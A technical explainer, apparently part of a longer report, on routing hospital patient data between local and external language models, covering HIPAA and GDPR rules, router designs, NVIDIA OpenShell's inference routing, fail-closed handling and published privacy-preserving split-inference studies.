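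*AgentKernel* (2026) proposes dividing the work between two layers. The first, which has access to the agent's identity and the source of its inputs, would list what a tool may do, and the kernel would enforce that list. The paper reports no measurements of this design, but the design is consistent with the results from *guardscope*, where the actions the permission system missed were almost entirely different from those the kernel control missed. The hospital would still need the first layer to recognise that the page address contained a patient's details.

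## Routing rules that keep regulated data on local models

The imaginary hospital's router sends anything about a named patient to the local model, but the law doesn't necessarily require that. Under both US and EU rules, a hospital can send patient data to an outside company if it meets certain conditions. Local routing is one way to comply, but it isn't sufficient by itself.

### When an external model is lawful

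The main US health privacy rules implement a 1996 law known as HIPAA and appear in the eCFR's *Part 164—Security and Privacy*. Under these rules, a company that handles patient data on a hospital's behalf is a *business associate*. Section 164.502(e), reproduced in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, allows a hospital to disclose patient data to a business associate once the hospital "obtains satisfactory assurance" that the company will safeguard the data. In practice this means a written contract, which under section 164.504(e) must limit what the company does with the data, require it to report breaches, and bind its subcontractors to the same restrictions.

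A US hospital with such a contract can use an external model to draft discharge letters, but it usually has to limit what it discloses to the minimum necessary for the purpose. A harness that resends a whole record to shorten one paragraph might exceed that minimum.

HIPAA's privacy rules no longer apply once a hospital has de-identified the data by one of the two methods in Section 164.514. An expert can determine that the risk of identifying anyone is very small, or the hospital can remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, record numbers and all parts of a date except the year. With the second method, the hospital must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify the patient.

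In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits the processing of health data unless an exception applies, and one exception covers medical care. Article 28 lets a hospital have an outside company, called a *processor*, handle the data under a contract that requires the company to follow the hospital's documented instructions and get authorisation before it brings in another processor. If the data leaves the European Economic Area, the hospital also needs a legal basis for the transfer, such as a European Commission decision that the destination protects data adequately, or Commission-approved standard contract terms. Member states can add conditions for health data. France, for example, requires companies that host it for others to hold a special certification.

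The GDPR is stricter than HIPAA about data that someone could link back to a person. *Pseudonymised* data has had its direct identifiers replaced, but whoever holds the key can restore them. In *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), known as EDPS v SRB, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered whether such data is still personal data for a company without the key. An EU agency had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of a failed bank and passed some of them, pseudonymised, to the auditing company Deloitte. The agency had not told the commenters that Deloitte would receive their data.

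The Court held that pseudonymised data isn't always personal data for everyone who holds it, because a recipient may have no effective way to identify the people concerned. But it also held that the agency's duty to inform people depends on whether the agency itself can identify them when it collects the data. The agency could, so it had to tell the commenters about Deloitte whether or not Deloitte could identify them.

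The ruling interprets a separate regulation for EU institutions, but A&O Shearman's *CJEU clarifies concept of personal data for a transfer of pseudonymised data* describes that regulation as closely modelled on the GDPR. If the same reasoning applies to a hospital that replaces patients' names with codes, the coded record might not be personal data for the model provider. It would still be personal data for the hospital, which would have to tell patients about the provider. *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection* (Chiara, 2025) calls this a relative approach. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding a version of this approach to the GDPR's definition of personal data, which would need the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council.

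A local model avoids the transfer question and reduces the number of companies that hold the record. The hospital still has to tell patients how it uses their data, secure the machine and control which staff can read the prompts. If a supplier maintains the machine remotely and can read the data on it, the hospital will probably need a processor contract with that supplier.

### Four rules

A hospital that has decided to keep some data on its local model needs a rule that a router can apply.

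| Rule | How the router chooses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed route per workload | Every call from the discharge agent goes to the local model | Staff may put patient data into a different agent |
| Data source with a session label | Calls go to the local model once the session has read from the record system | Data may arrive from an unlabelled source, or the label may get lost |
| Detection of sensitive content | A detector reads each call, and the local model gets those with patient data | The detector misses some patient data |
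| Redact, then send | Software removes identifiers and sends the rest to the external model | The remaining details may identify the patient |

A fixed route is the easiest to test because it doesn't depend on a request's contents. It also keeps harmless work local, such as a general question about letter layout. It doesn't protect a draft letter that a doctor pastes into the hospital's general writing assistant if that assistant uses the external model.

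The session label follows the data instead of the job. It uses the two-state monitor from Schneider's example, applied to model calls:

```
when a doctor opens a session from a patient's chart,
or a tool returns data from the record system:
    label[session] = "restricted"

before every model call:
    if label[session] == "open":
        use either model
    else:
        use the local model, or refuse
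```

The first condition matters because a doctor may type a patient's name or diagnosis before the agent reads any record. The last two lines cover a session whose label is missing. No line changes "restricted" back to "open", so the doctor has to start a new session without the old context to use the external model again. The enforcement point in front of the record system should set the label, because the harness could fail to set it.

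A detector can recognise patient data from any source, including pasted text. It has to run inside the hospital and read the full context, since the doctor's latest sentence may contain nothing sensitive. Simple detectors look for particular words or formats. Guatulabs' *Privacy-Routed LLM Inference*, a developer's blog post, describes a router that kept a query local if it contained words such as "bank" or "password". It was easy to evade, for instance by asking about "financial liquidity instruments". This is one person's experience, but a medical word list would have the same problem, because a note can describe an illness without using any listed word. A detector built on a language model can handle more varied wording, but hostile text in the context may mislead it, as it misled most of the judges that Ray tested.

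Redaction sends the external model an altered copy and restores the identifiers afterwards:

```
coded_text, key = replace names, numbers and dates in context
draft = external_model(coded_text)
letter = put the originals back into draft, using key
```

The key stays in the hospital. The software could turn dates into "day 1" and "day 4" so that the model can still describe the course of the stay. The software can find the patient's name and number reliably if it takes the exact values from the record system. Apache Magpie, a set of tools for open-source projects, uses a similar design, in which the calling program specifies each field to redact and the redactor doesn't have to infer them.

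Free text is harder to redact. A note that mentions "the mayor's wife, who fell at Saturday's parade" contains no name or number, but anyone in the town could identify her. Under HIPAA, a hospital that knows this cannot treat the note as de-identified. The external model may also change a placeholder so that the software can't restore the identifier it replaced. Only experiments can establish how often redaction misses an identifier or damages a letter.

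The four rules can work together. The hospital could give the discharge agent a fixed local route, label any other session that reads a record, and use a detector to look for patient data in the sessions that remain unlabelled.

### What a 98% detector lets through

Suppose the hospital's agents make 10,000 model calls a day, and 800 of them contain patient data. A detector with 98% *recall* identifies 98% of those 800 calls, so 784 stay local and the other 16 go to the external model.

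If the detector also raises a false alarm on 5% of the 9,200 harmless calls, it keeps 460 of them local. The local model then has to handle 1,244 calls a day instead of 800, and more than a third of them didn't need to stay local.

The recall figure is per call, but a single missed call in a session is enough to leak a patient's record. Suppose the 800 calls come from 40 sessions of 20 calls each, and every call resends the record. If the detector misses each call with probability *m*, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one leak in *n* calls is 1 − (1 − *m*)^*n*. With *m* = 0.02 and *n* = 20, that is about 33%. If the detector instead catches either every call in a session or none of them, the chance is 2%.

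An average of 16 calls leak per day whether the errors within a session coincide or are independent. The leaks come from an average of 0.8 sessions a day, with 20 leaks each, when the errors coincide, and from about 13 sessions when they are independent. Independent errors are much worse for patients, because one leaked call is enough to disclose a record.

Real errors probably fall between these extremes. A detector that misses an unusual phrase in a record will tend to miss it again when the harness resends the record. But the context grows, and the harness may shorten or rewrite it, so the detector could miss a record on the fifteenth call that it caught on the fourth.

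The hospital can reduce the leaks by having the router label a session once the detector finds patient data in it and keep all the session's later calls local. A session then leaks only if the detector misses the first call that contains the record.

| Use of the detector | Errors within a session | Sessions that leak, of 40 | Calls that leak, of 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges each call separately | Coincide fully | 0.8 | 16 |
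| Judges each call separately | Independent | 13.3 | 16 |
| Labels the session permanently | Coincide fully | 0.8 | 16 |
| Labels the session permanently | Independent | 0.8 | 0.8 |

A false alarm also keeps the rest of the session on the local model. If each call has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, a harmless session of 20 calls has a 64% chance of at least one, so most long sessions would end up on the local model. If the false alarms all fall in the same sessions, that chance is 5%.

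A label based on the data source avoids this problem because it covers every call after the agent reads from the record system, however the record is worded. Its error rate is the share of patient data that arrives some other way. If doctors paste patient details into unlabelled sessions, and these account for 3% of the 800 calls, 24 calls a day leak, compared with 16 for the detector. The source label does better than the detector only if less than 2% of the calls with patient data come from unlabelled sources.

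Using the label and the detector together is better than using either alone. The label covers 776 of the 800 calls, and the detector catches 98% of the other 24, which leaves about one leaked call every two days. This assumes that the detector does as well on pasted text as on records, which the hospital would need to test. Pasted text is often a fragment without a name or heading, so the detector may well do worse.

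### OpenShell's privacy router

In its launch announcement, NVIDIA described a privacy router as a main part of OpenShell. It said the router "keeps sensitive context on-device" with local models and uses external models such as Claude and GPT only when policy allows. The technical documentation describes a configured route, the first of the four rules, although the announcement suggests a router that judges each request.

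According to NVIDIA's *Inference Routing*, a program in the sandbox sends its model calls to `https://inference.local`. The router removes any credential the program supplied and keeps only a few approved headers. It then replaces the requested model name with the configured one, adds the real credential and forwards the call. An operator configures one provider and one model for each gateway, and every sandbox on that gateway uses them. The router refuses calls in a format the provider doesn't support, but no step depends on whether a call contains patient data. In July 2026, NVIDIA's *About Inference Routing*, from the NemoClaw manual, also described requests as going to the provider and model selected during setup.

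A configured route improves security because the router overwrites the model name if a hostile web page causes the agent to request an external model.

Requests sent to the address can go to an external model despite the word "local" in its name, because the configured provider can be Anthropic or any cloud company with a compatible interface. The OpenShell developer pimlock writes in *Improvements to inference routing* that the address was originally meant for a local model, and that the project added external ones for cases where running a local model was impossible, for example because there was no suitable processor. Even a local server may pass requests on. According to NVIDIA's manual, Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own machine, also offers cloud-hosted models, whose names end in `:cloud`.

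An operator can also switch the provider with one command, and running sandboxes pick up the change within about five seconds. If someone at the hospital selected an external provider by mistake, every discharge session on that gateway would start sending records to it. NVIDIA's marketing page about NemoClaw, *Which Agent Runtime Ensures Model Inference Never Leaves the Operator's Private Network?* (2026), claims that with a local backend and two other layers in place, requests cannot reach external services "even in the event of misconfiguration". That could hold for mistakes by the agent or in one sandbox's settings, but not for a mistake in the route itself.

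The router also handles only calls to its own address. If a program calls an external model directly, OpenShell checks the call against the ordinary network rules. To keep everything local, the hospital has to put a local server behind `inference.local` and leave external model providers out of the network rules, as NVIDIA's *Which agent sandbox keeps all inference prompts on local hardware* (2026) advises. OpenShell blocks unlisted destinations by default, so leaving providers out requires no configuration unless someone has already added one.

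#### Plans for routing by content

In the same discussion, pimlock describes routing by content as a longer-term aim. The router would inspect a prompt, send it to a local model if it contained sensitive data, and otherwise allow an external one. The router would first have to support several models at once. One option is to let the agent choose among them by putting the provider's name in the address. A separate check would then have to stop an agent that had read a patient's record from choosing an external provider.

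OpenShell has since added supervisor middleware, which can inspect content. The supervisor passes a request to a checking program, which can allow, refuse or change it. But the design proposal excludes model routing, which NVIDIA tracks as separate work. The hospital could therefore use middleware to refuse a request that would send patient data to an external model, but its own harness would have to resend the request to the local model. NVIDIA doesn't specify in the middleware documentation whether these checks also apply to `inference.local`, so the hospital would have to test that.

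More recent announcements don't close the gap. In October 2026, NVIDIA listed four key components of OpenShell, and the privacy router was not among them. In December, *NVIDIA Local AI Systems Give America Private, Secure Access to Open Source* (Delgado, 2026) described a desktop agent from the software company ServiceNow that combines OpenShell with a router called Switchyard. Switchyard starts with smaller, cheaper models and moves to larger ones when needed. But NVIDIA describes the router's criteria as capability, cost and latency, so it could pass a difficult question about a patient to a larger external model.

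A hospital that wanted session labels with OpenShell could put its own router behind `inference.local`, since the configured provider can be any server with a compatible interface. The router would need to know which session each call came from, but the harness couldn't send this in a custom header because OpenShell removes unapproved headers. It would be simpler to run two gateways, one with the local model and one with the external model, and to use the first for every session that may read a patient record. Each session would then have a label from the start, but the label couldn't change if a session on the second gateway turned out to involve a patient. The hospital would therefore have to deny sessions on the second gateway access to the record system.

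### When the local model is down

Many systems switch to another provider when a model fails to respond. If a router that protects patient data does this, an outage causes a leak. Guatulabs reports making this mistake. To stay available, its system sent the request to a cloud provider when the local model timed out.

Suppose the hospital's 800 daily calls with patient data are spread evenly over ten hours. If the local model is down for one hour and the router falls back to the external model, it sends 80 of those calls outside the hospital, as many as the 98% detector misses in five days.

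An outage can happen on a working machine if the model responds too slowly. By default, OpenShell allows 60 seconds for each model call, and a local model on modest hardware may need longer to read a long record and write a letter. If the harness has its own list of backup providers, it may treat the timeout as a failure and try the next one. A router rule can't prevent this because the second call goes directly to the other provider, so the hospital also needs to block that provider's address in the network rules.

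To fail closed, the router should send a restricted call to a second local model if there is one, and otherwise queue it or return an error. The second model could be smaller, as long as doctors know that its drafts need closer checking. If neither model is available, the doctor writes the letter by hand. A hospital with a suitable contract might decide in advance that staff may use the external provider in an emergency. The disclosure could then be lawful, but a person should make that choice rather than an automatic fallback, and the system should record it.

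The content check can also fail. In the July 2026 version of NVIDIA's *Supervisor Middleware*, OpenShell refuses a request by default if the checking program is unavailable, takes too long or receives more text than it can accept. The default time limit is half a second, which may be too short for a detector that uses a language model. An operator can choose `fail_open` instead, which skips the failed check and lets the request continue. A request over the size limit can then go out unchecked, and long requests are the most likely to contain an entire patient record. By December, *Supervisor Middleware* described newer web-request checks that accept text of any size and always block the request if they fail.

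### Summaries, memory and delegated work

A session label protects a record only while the data stays in that session. Harnesses often move data elsewhere in a different form.

When a context becomes too long, the harness may use a model to summarise it. If it sends this request to a separate, cheaper model and the router doesn't treat the request as part of the labelled session, the full record goes to an external model. If the harness starts a new session with the summary, that session contains the diagnosis without its label.

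Memory has the same weakness, but over a longer period. Suppose the discharge agent saves a note that the patient in bed 12 takes apixaban and has poor kidney function. A week later, an agent in an unlabelled session reads the note while planning the ward's staffing. That session hasn't accessed the record system, so the router allows it to use the external model.

The solution is to attach labels to data as well as sessions. A summary, note or file gets the strictest label of anything that went into it, much as FIDES combines the labels of source data. A session that reads a labelled item becomes restricted, and so does any agent that receives text from that session. If the memory store can't hold labels, the hospital can give restricted sessions their own store and keep open sessions out of it.

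Under this rule, labels spread. If one restricted note enters a memory that every agent reads, all later sessions become restricted and the external model goes unused. Someone may then be tempted to switch the rule off. A better response is to let a trained person, or a program with a narrow task, release particular items. For example, a program could release a ward's daily number of discharges without the patients' details.

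Updating a harness can also introduce new model calls. Apache Magpie requires the project's management committee to approve each additional model step, such as a summariser or classifier, so that no tool can add one unnoticed. A hospital could apply the same rule to updates of its discharge agent and test where each new call goes.

### Data that bypasses the router

A router handles only model calls, but agents also send data in other ways, such as in the address of a web page they request. A tool may also call an external model itself. Suppose the hospital adds a tool that translates letters for patients. The agent's own model calls stay local, but the tool server sends each letter to a translation company. The hospital needs to check where every tool sends data and apply the session label to tool calls as well.

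The software around the agent can also send data to outside services. Logs can leak the same data as model calls, because a crash report may include the text the agent was processing, and a monitoring service may record whole prompts to help developers find faults. A search tool may send documents to an outside service that converts them to numerical form for indexing. The agent's model doesn't control these transfers, and better routing of model calls doesn't affect them.

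Network rules can stop many of them if the software runs inside the sandbox. Content checks cover less. NVIDIA lists several kinds of traffic its middleware can't inspect, including direct database connections and any connection the operator has told OpenShell not to decrypt.

The type of connection can matter for model calls too. The design proposal, *rfc-0009* (pimlock, 2026), limited the first version to web requests. That version would inspect the request that opens a WebSocket connection, such as the ones OpenAI offers, but not the messages that follow. The December version can inspect the text messages an agent sends, but not binary ones. If the detector misses the record when it is first sent, the provider already has the data, and the detector may not get another chance to find it because the harness sends only new material after the first call on such a connection.

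### Confidential computing as a middle option

A hospital may want to use a larger model than it can run itself, without letting an external provider read its records. *Confidential computing* partly solves this problem. The provider runs the model in an area of memory that the processor encrypts and isolates, so the provider's staff and the machine's ordinary operating system can't read the data there.

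The hospital has to confirm that it is connecting to such a system and not to an ordinary server. It does this through *attestation*, which works in four steps:

1. The processor calculates a fingerprint of the software in the protected area.
2. It signs the fingerprint with a key that the hospital can trace to the manufacturer.
3. The hospital's router compares the fingerprint with that of a version it has approved.
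4. If they match, the router opens an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected area and sends the record through it.

If the fingerprint is wrong or missing, the router should refuse to send the record, as it would during an outage. The hospital has to approve a new fingerprint whenever the provider updates its software. It also needs a way to know what the approved version does, because a correct fingerprint would give no protection if the software saved every prompt to an ordinary disk. If the model runs on a graphics processor, the protection and the attestation must cover that processor too.

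The hospital still trusts the manufacturer's design, and someone with physical access to the machine may be able to defeat it. The 2025 TEE.fail attack extracted attestation keys from protected Intel systems using inexpensive equipment placed between the processor and its memory. An attacker with such a key could make an unprotected machine look like a protected one.

Legally, processing records in a provider's protected area also falls between using a local model and using an ordinary external one. ZwillGen (2016), a law firm, reports US health department guidance that a cloud provider is a business associate even if it holds only encrypted patient data and has no key. The guidance predates this use of language models, but a provider that processes records in a protected area seems to be at least as closely involved with the data. A US hospital will therefore probably need a contract with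 the provider. In the EU, the provider's inability to read a record might affect whether that record counts as personal data for the provider, but the hospital would still have its own duties.

The router can treat confidential computing as a third destination. The hospital could keep ordinary discharge letters on the local model, send unusually complex cases to an attested external model under contract, and reserve the ordinary external model for sessions without patient data. The session label would then need three values instead of two. A restricted session should never move to a less protected destination just because the preferred one is busy.

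## Experiments on dividing work between local and external models

A hospital that keeps every restricted session on its local model loses quality on tasks that a stronger external model would do better. Researchers have tried to recover some of that quality by having the local model handle the private material while the external model helps without receiving all of it. Most of these methods extend the "redact, then send" rule. They differ mainly in what information leaves the organisation.

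### The price of staying local

In *PAAC*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave the same tasks to Qwen3-4B, a model small enough to run on a personal computer, and to Gemini 3 Flash, an external model. Both models received the tasks in full.

| Task | Qwen3-4B | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| School maths problems | 95.7% | 99.0% |
| Airline customer service | 49.3% | 88.7% |
| Retail customer service | 37.7% | 59.6% |
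| Open-ended research questions (GAIA) | 5.0% | 48.3% |

The gap was 3 percentage points on short maths problems and 22 to 43 points on tasks that required an agent to use tools over several steps. The GAIA figures come from only 20 questions.

Neither model is the best of its kind. The European university hospital's Qwen3-235B has almost 60 times as many parameters as Qwen3-4B, and Google's Pro models generally did better than its Flash models when Yuan and colleagues tried both as the external half of their system. The table therefore doesn't show how much quality a hospital with a good server would lose, but it suggests the loss is larger on long tasks than on short ones. A discharge letter takes only three or four model calls, though each may involve a long record.

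### A rewritten request

In *PAPILLON* (Li, Raghuram and colleagues, 2024), the local model rewrites the user's request so that it reveals less. The external model answers the rewritten request, and the local model uses that answer and the original request to write the final response.

The test set was 237 requests that people had sent to ChatGPT, such as job applications, business questions and quoted emails. Each contained personal details, about three on average. A language model judged the results. *Quality* is the share of responses at least as good as ChatGPT's original ones, and *leakage* is the average share of a request's personal details that remain in the text sent out.

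| Set-up | Quality | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini with the original request | 88.2% | 100% |
| PAPILLON, with Llama-3.1-8B as the local model and GPT-4o-mini as the external one | 85.5% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B alone | 81.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini with the personal details blacked out | 77.2% | 0% |

Blacking out the details and sending the rest gave worse answers than not using the external model. PAPILLON did better than the local model alone, but only by 4 points, or about nine requests. That gain is uncertain, because human raters agreed with the judge's quality verdicts only 65–71% of the time. The external provider's charge for the whole test rose from $0.063 to $0.076 because the replies were longer, even though the rewritten requests were shorter.

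A larger local model wasn't necessarily more discreet. Mistral-Small, which has 22 billion parameters, matched Llama-3.1-8B on quality but leaked 27.4% of the details.

Rewriting can also change the task. One user wanted a better version of an email proposing an Uber as the cheapest way to collect some equipment. The local model turned this into a general question about shipping electronics safely. No personal details leaked, but the final email recommended a specialist carrier instead of an Uber. A similar error in a discharge letter could change a treatment plan.

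Yuan and colleagues later adapted PAPILLON for agents that use tools, with Qwen3-4B doing the rewriting, and measured average leakage of 87–95%. The local model, the tasks and the list of sensitive items all differed from those in the original study. A leakage rate therefore applies only to the set-up tested, and a hospital can't assume that its own would match the original 7.5%.

### Placeholders for sensitive values

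In PAAC, the local model only proposes which words to hide, following a list of categories the user wrote. An ordinary program replaces each one with a placeholder that shows its type, such as `DATE_1`, and keeps the originals in a table on the user's machine. The external model plans the work using the placeholders. To find what remains of someone's bank balance after rent, for example, it can propose subtracting `RENT` from `BALANCE` without receiving either amount.

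The program then puts the real values into the proposed tool call, and the tool runs. The local model summarises the result, and the program hides the sensitive values in that summary before sending it out. Once a value is in the table, the program replaces it in every later message, even if the local model overlooks it.

The invented request below shows how this differs from rewriting.

| Version | Text |
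|---|---|
| Original, which stays in the hospital | Turn these notes into a paragraph for the family doctor: Maria Keller, 81, admitted 3 March after a fall. Takes apixaban 5 mg twice a day. Poor kidney function. |
| Sent after rewriting, as in PAPILLON | Write a short paragraph for a family doctor about an older patient who came to hospital after a fall, takes regular medication and has a long-term condition. Leave out personal details. |
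| Sent with placeholders, as in PAAC | Turn these notes into a paragraph for the family doctor: NAME_1, AGE_1, admitted DATE_1 after a fall. Takes apixaban 5 mg twice a day. Poor kidney function. |

The rewritten version reveals less, but the external model can write only a generic paragraph from it, and the local model has to add the medical facts. With the placeholder version, the external model can flag that the dose may be wrong for someone with poor kidney function, unless the hospital also hides drug names and doses. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in travel planning, where a model can't use what it has learned about a city if the city's name is hidden.

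The PAAC experiments used Qwen3-4B as the local model and Gemini 3 Flash as the external one. Leakage here is the share of sensitive items that remain word for word in the text sent out. The strictest setting hid names, dates, payment details and similar items. It also hid prices and products in the customer-service tasks, and web addresses and search results in GAIA.

| Task | Correct, nothing hidden | Correct, strictest setting | Leakage, strictest setting |
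|---|---|---|---|
| Airline customer service | 84.7% | 64.0% | 15.7% |
| Retail customer service | 89.8% | 58.5% | 16.2% |
| GAIA | 58.3% | 31.7% | 20.0% |

With nothing hidden, PAAC beat Gemini 3 Flash working alone on two of the three tasks, so part of its strength comes from having a second model check each step. Hiding the sensitive items lowered its accuracy by 21 to 31 points. Yuan and colleagues' claim that PAAC's accuracy is stable when privacy rules tighten holds for one variant on GAIA, which stayed near 60%, but not for the version in the table. At the strictest setting, PAAC still did better than Qwen3-4B had done alone with nothing hidden.

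The placeholders hide values from the model provider but not from the tools, so the hospital still needs its network rules for web lookups.

Hiding the values also takes time. On an Apple M4 Pro computer, the local model's share of an airline task took 47 seconds. The first message took 30 of those seconds because it contained the customer's full record. A hospital server would probably be faster, but a patient's record may be longer.

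### Random substitutes and a returned outline

*PRISM* (Zhan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) combines routing with random changes to the text. A detector on the local machine looks for names, places and other sensitive items, and a small routing model uses the results to choose one of three routes. Harmless requests go to the external model unchanged, and highly sensitive ones stay local. For requests in between, the software swaps each detected item for a random substitute and asks the external model for an outline of the answer. The local model then writes the full answer from the outline and the original request.

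The random swaps are meant to satisfy *local differential privacy*, a mathematical limit on how much an observer can learn from altered data. "Local" means that the alteration happens before the data leaves the user's machine. A method *M* satisfies the limit with parameter *ε* if, for any two possible originals *x* and *x′* and any output *y*,

Pr[*M*(*x*) = *y*] ≤ e^*ε* × Pr[*M*(*x′*) = *y*].

When *ε* is small, the provider is almost as likely to receive the word "warfarin" for a patient on apixaban as for one on warfarin, so it learns little about which drug the patient takes.

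PRISM uses a method called *randomised response*. If there are *K* possible values, the software sends the true one with probability

*p* = e^*ε* / (e^*ε* + *K* − 1)

and otherwise picks one of the others at random. With ten drugs and *ε* = 1, it sends the true drug 23% of the time and each other drug 8.5% of the time. With *ε* = 5, it sends the true drug 94% of the time. A larger *ε* therefore means less noise and weaker protection.

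PRISM applies this first to an item's category, such as "name" or "place", and then to its value. It divides a total *ε* between the two steps, giving the category step a larger share when the category is more sensitive. By PRISM's formula, this weakens protection for the category, although Zhan and colleagues describe it as stronger. For the most sensitive items, the whole total goes to the category step, so the software usually keeps the true category and picks the value completely at random. This would hide a patient's name well but usually reveal that it was a name.

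Changing the category can also produce nonsense. When Yuan and colleagues ran PRISM on a maths problem about an $80,000 house, the altered text gave the price as "$admin@clinic.net". A plausible substitute, such as a wrong dose, may be worse, because the external model can reason from it with no sign of the error. PRISM relies on the local model to correct such errors when it writes the final answer.

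The mathematical guarantee applies only to items the detector finds. Yuan and colleagues express this as a lower bound on leakage. If a text contains *S* sensitive items on average and the detector finds a share *r* of them, at least (1 − *r*) × *S* items leak on average, however well the software disguises the rest. If a record contains 200 sensitive items and the detector finds 95% of them, about 10 would be sent unchanged. The bound assumes that the software leaves undetected text unchanged, as PRISM and PAAC do.

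Zhan and colleagues tested PRISM on 160 requests about travel, medicine, banking and general knowledge. GPT-4o graded the answers from 1 to 10.

| Method | Quality | Time | Energy used by the local machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| External model only | 8.14 | 5.1 s | 296 J |
| PRISM | 6.88 | 7.9 s | 687 J |
| Local model only | 5.09 | 17.8 s | 1,574 J |

These are averages over all three routes, and a quarter of the requests were general-knowledge questions with little to hide, so the table doesn't show how good the answers based on outlines were. The local models were very small, with 1 to 4 billion parameters, and ran on a laptop.

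The study relied on the mathematical guarantee, so it didn't measure leakage. Yuan and colleagues measured it in a version of PRISM adapted for agents and found that, on average, 42–55% of sensitive items still leaked.

### Questions about a record that stays in the hospital

*Minions* (Narayan, Biderman and colleagues, 2025) keeps the document on the local machine and sends the external model only the question about it, whereas the methods above alter the text before sending it. The external model writes a short program that splits the document into pieces and creates a simple task for each, such as "find the latest kidney test result". The local model carries out these tasks in parallel and drops the pieces with nothing relevant. The remaining answers go to the external model, which either gives a final answer or requests more information.

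One of the tests, LongHealth, consists of questions about long patient records. GPT-4o was the external model and a Llama model with 8 billion parameters was the local one.

| Method | Correct on LongHealth | External cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o reads the whole record | 74.8% | $0.301 |
| Minions | 74.0% | $0.054 |
| The two models chat freely, and only the local one reads the record | 63.5% | $0.010 |
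| Local model alone | 46.8% | $0 |

Minions almost matched GPT-4o at less than a fifth of the cost, based on January 2025 prices and counting local computing as free. Dividing the work helped because small models did badly with long texts and multi-part instructions. Both models tested are now old, but the method of division doesn't depend on them.

Narayan and colleagues aimed to save money and state that they do not address privacy. Each local answer includes an explanation and a citation from the document. If the question is about a patient's kidneys, the external model receives the kidney result, possibly with the sentence around it. Much less text leaves the hospital, which could help a US hospital limit disclosure to the minimum necessary, but the text that leaves is the part of the record most relevant to the question. The hospital could apply placeholders to these answers before sending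 them.

Minions also creates a security problem, because a program written by an external model runs on the machine that holds the record. The hospital would have to run the program in a sandbox with no network connection and let only the answers out.

### A task in disguise

A request can reveal its purpose even when placeholders or substitutes hide its values. *Ask Without Telling* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a public-health authority that must divide scarce medical supplies among hospitals during an outbreak. Without names and numbers, the request still describes hospitals with different priorities and a shortage to minimise, so the provider could infer that an emergency is developing.

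In the PriCon system, the local model turns the task into a different one with the same solution. The milder form changes only the setting, so the external model allocates processors to computing jobs instead of medical supplies to hospitals. The stronger form also changes the type of problem.

Suppose three hospitals need 8, 5 and 7 units of a supply, and only 10 are available. The authority wants to divide them so as to minimise the total harm from shortages, with some hospitals counting more than others. The local model can treat this as a search for the shortest route. Each point on the route is the number of units handed out so far, and the length of each step is the harm from the shortage at that hospital. If the shortest route is 0 → 6 → 8 → 10, the hospitals get 6, 2 and 2 units.

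The local model then rewrites the problem as one of sending data through a communications network at the lowest cost. The external model returns a general procedure for finding such a route, and the local model applies it to the real figures, which never leave the authority. If the procedure fails, the local model must also phrase its request for help in terms of the network.

Wang and colleagues tested PriCon on 100 tasks, including logic puzzles, budgeting and programming. The external model, DeepSeek-V4 Pro, tried to guess each task's setting and type from everything it had received.

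| Method | First guess correct | Tokens used by the external model, per task |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive values removed | 93–99% | 0.34–0.39 million |
| Real request hidden among 20 decoys | 3–30% | 11.4–12.7 million |
| PriCon, stronger form | 0% | 2.3–2.5 million |

The ranges cover three local models and separate guesses about the setting, the task type, and both together. PriCon used about seven times as many tokens as removing the values did, and about seven rounds of messages instead of one. Every method solved all the tasks, so the test can't show whether the disguise makes the external model's help less useful.

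The guesser had only the messages, but a real provider also knows who pays for the account, and a hospital that asks about communications networks may seem suspicious. One of the three "local" models was GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI runs on its own servers, so an organisation that copied that set-up would send the original task to OpenAI.

PriCon suits problems that keep their structure when the subject changes. Wang and colleagues say it is less suitable for questions about a particular medication, because the answer depends on the medication. PriCon could help the hospital plan staff rotas or bed use, but would be little help with a discharge letter.

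### Hiding the request from the router

All these designs assume that the organisation trusts the router, the component that decides where each request goes. If another company runs the router, that company could read every request, including those it sends to a local model. PPRoute addresses this with *secure multi-party computation*, in which several servers calculate a result together without any of them having the input.

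One common technique splits each number into random shares. To hide the number 7, the software could send 62 to one server and 45 to another. The shares add up to 107, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 100, but either share alone could belong to any number from 0 to 99. Each server can add hidden numbers by adding its own shares, but to multiply them, the servers must exchange messages. A routing model performs many multiplications and comparisons, so the same decision takes far more communication than it would on readable text. The protection fails if the servers' operators combine their shares.

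This kind of routing protects a request only from the router, because the model that receives the request still has to read it. A hospital that runs its own router has little need for this protection.

### What the privacy scores leave out

The scores mostly count listed items, so they miss clues like the fall at the parade that could identify the mayor's wife. Such clues can also link separate notes, such as two that mention the same man's black dog. That example comes from Zhan and colleagues, but their own detector looks for names, places and similar items and would probably miss the dog. Li and colleagues also tested only explicit details, and they acknowledge that medical conditions are private but harder to extract.

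Yuan and colleagues checked whether Gemini 3 Flash could work out the hidden values from the surrounding text. It recovered 0.7% of the numbers in maths problems and none of the names in puzzles about family relationships. But the people in those problems are fictional, so there is nothing outside the text to match them with, whereas someone could match the note about the mayor's wife with a report in the local newspaper.

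An average leak rate also doesn't show how many patients are affected. PAPILLON's 7.5% is the share of details that leaked. Each request had about three details, so the share of requests that leaked anything could range from about 7.5%, if each leaking request revealed all its details, to about 22.5%, if each revealed only one.

Repeated calls weaken the protection. Suppose a harness sends the same record 20 times and draws a new random drug name each time, with ten possible drugs and *ε* = 1. On average, the true drug appears 4.6 times and each of the others 1.7 times, so the provider can often pick it out by counting. In the worst case the values of *ε* add up, and the guarantee for 20 calls is only *ε* = 20, which is almost no protection. Using the same substitute every time prevents this. But if the substitute also stays the same across sessions, the provider can collect everything the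 hospital sends about `NAME_1`. Wang and colleagues scored whole multi-round consultations, which is a better test than scoring single messages, but they didn't test what a provider could learn from many consultations by one customer.

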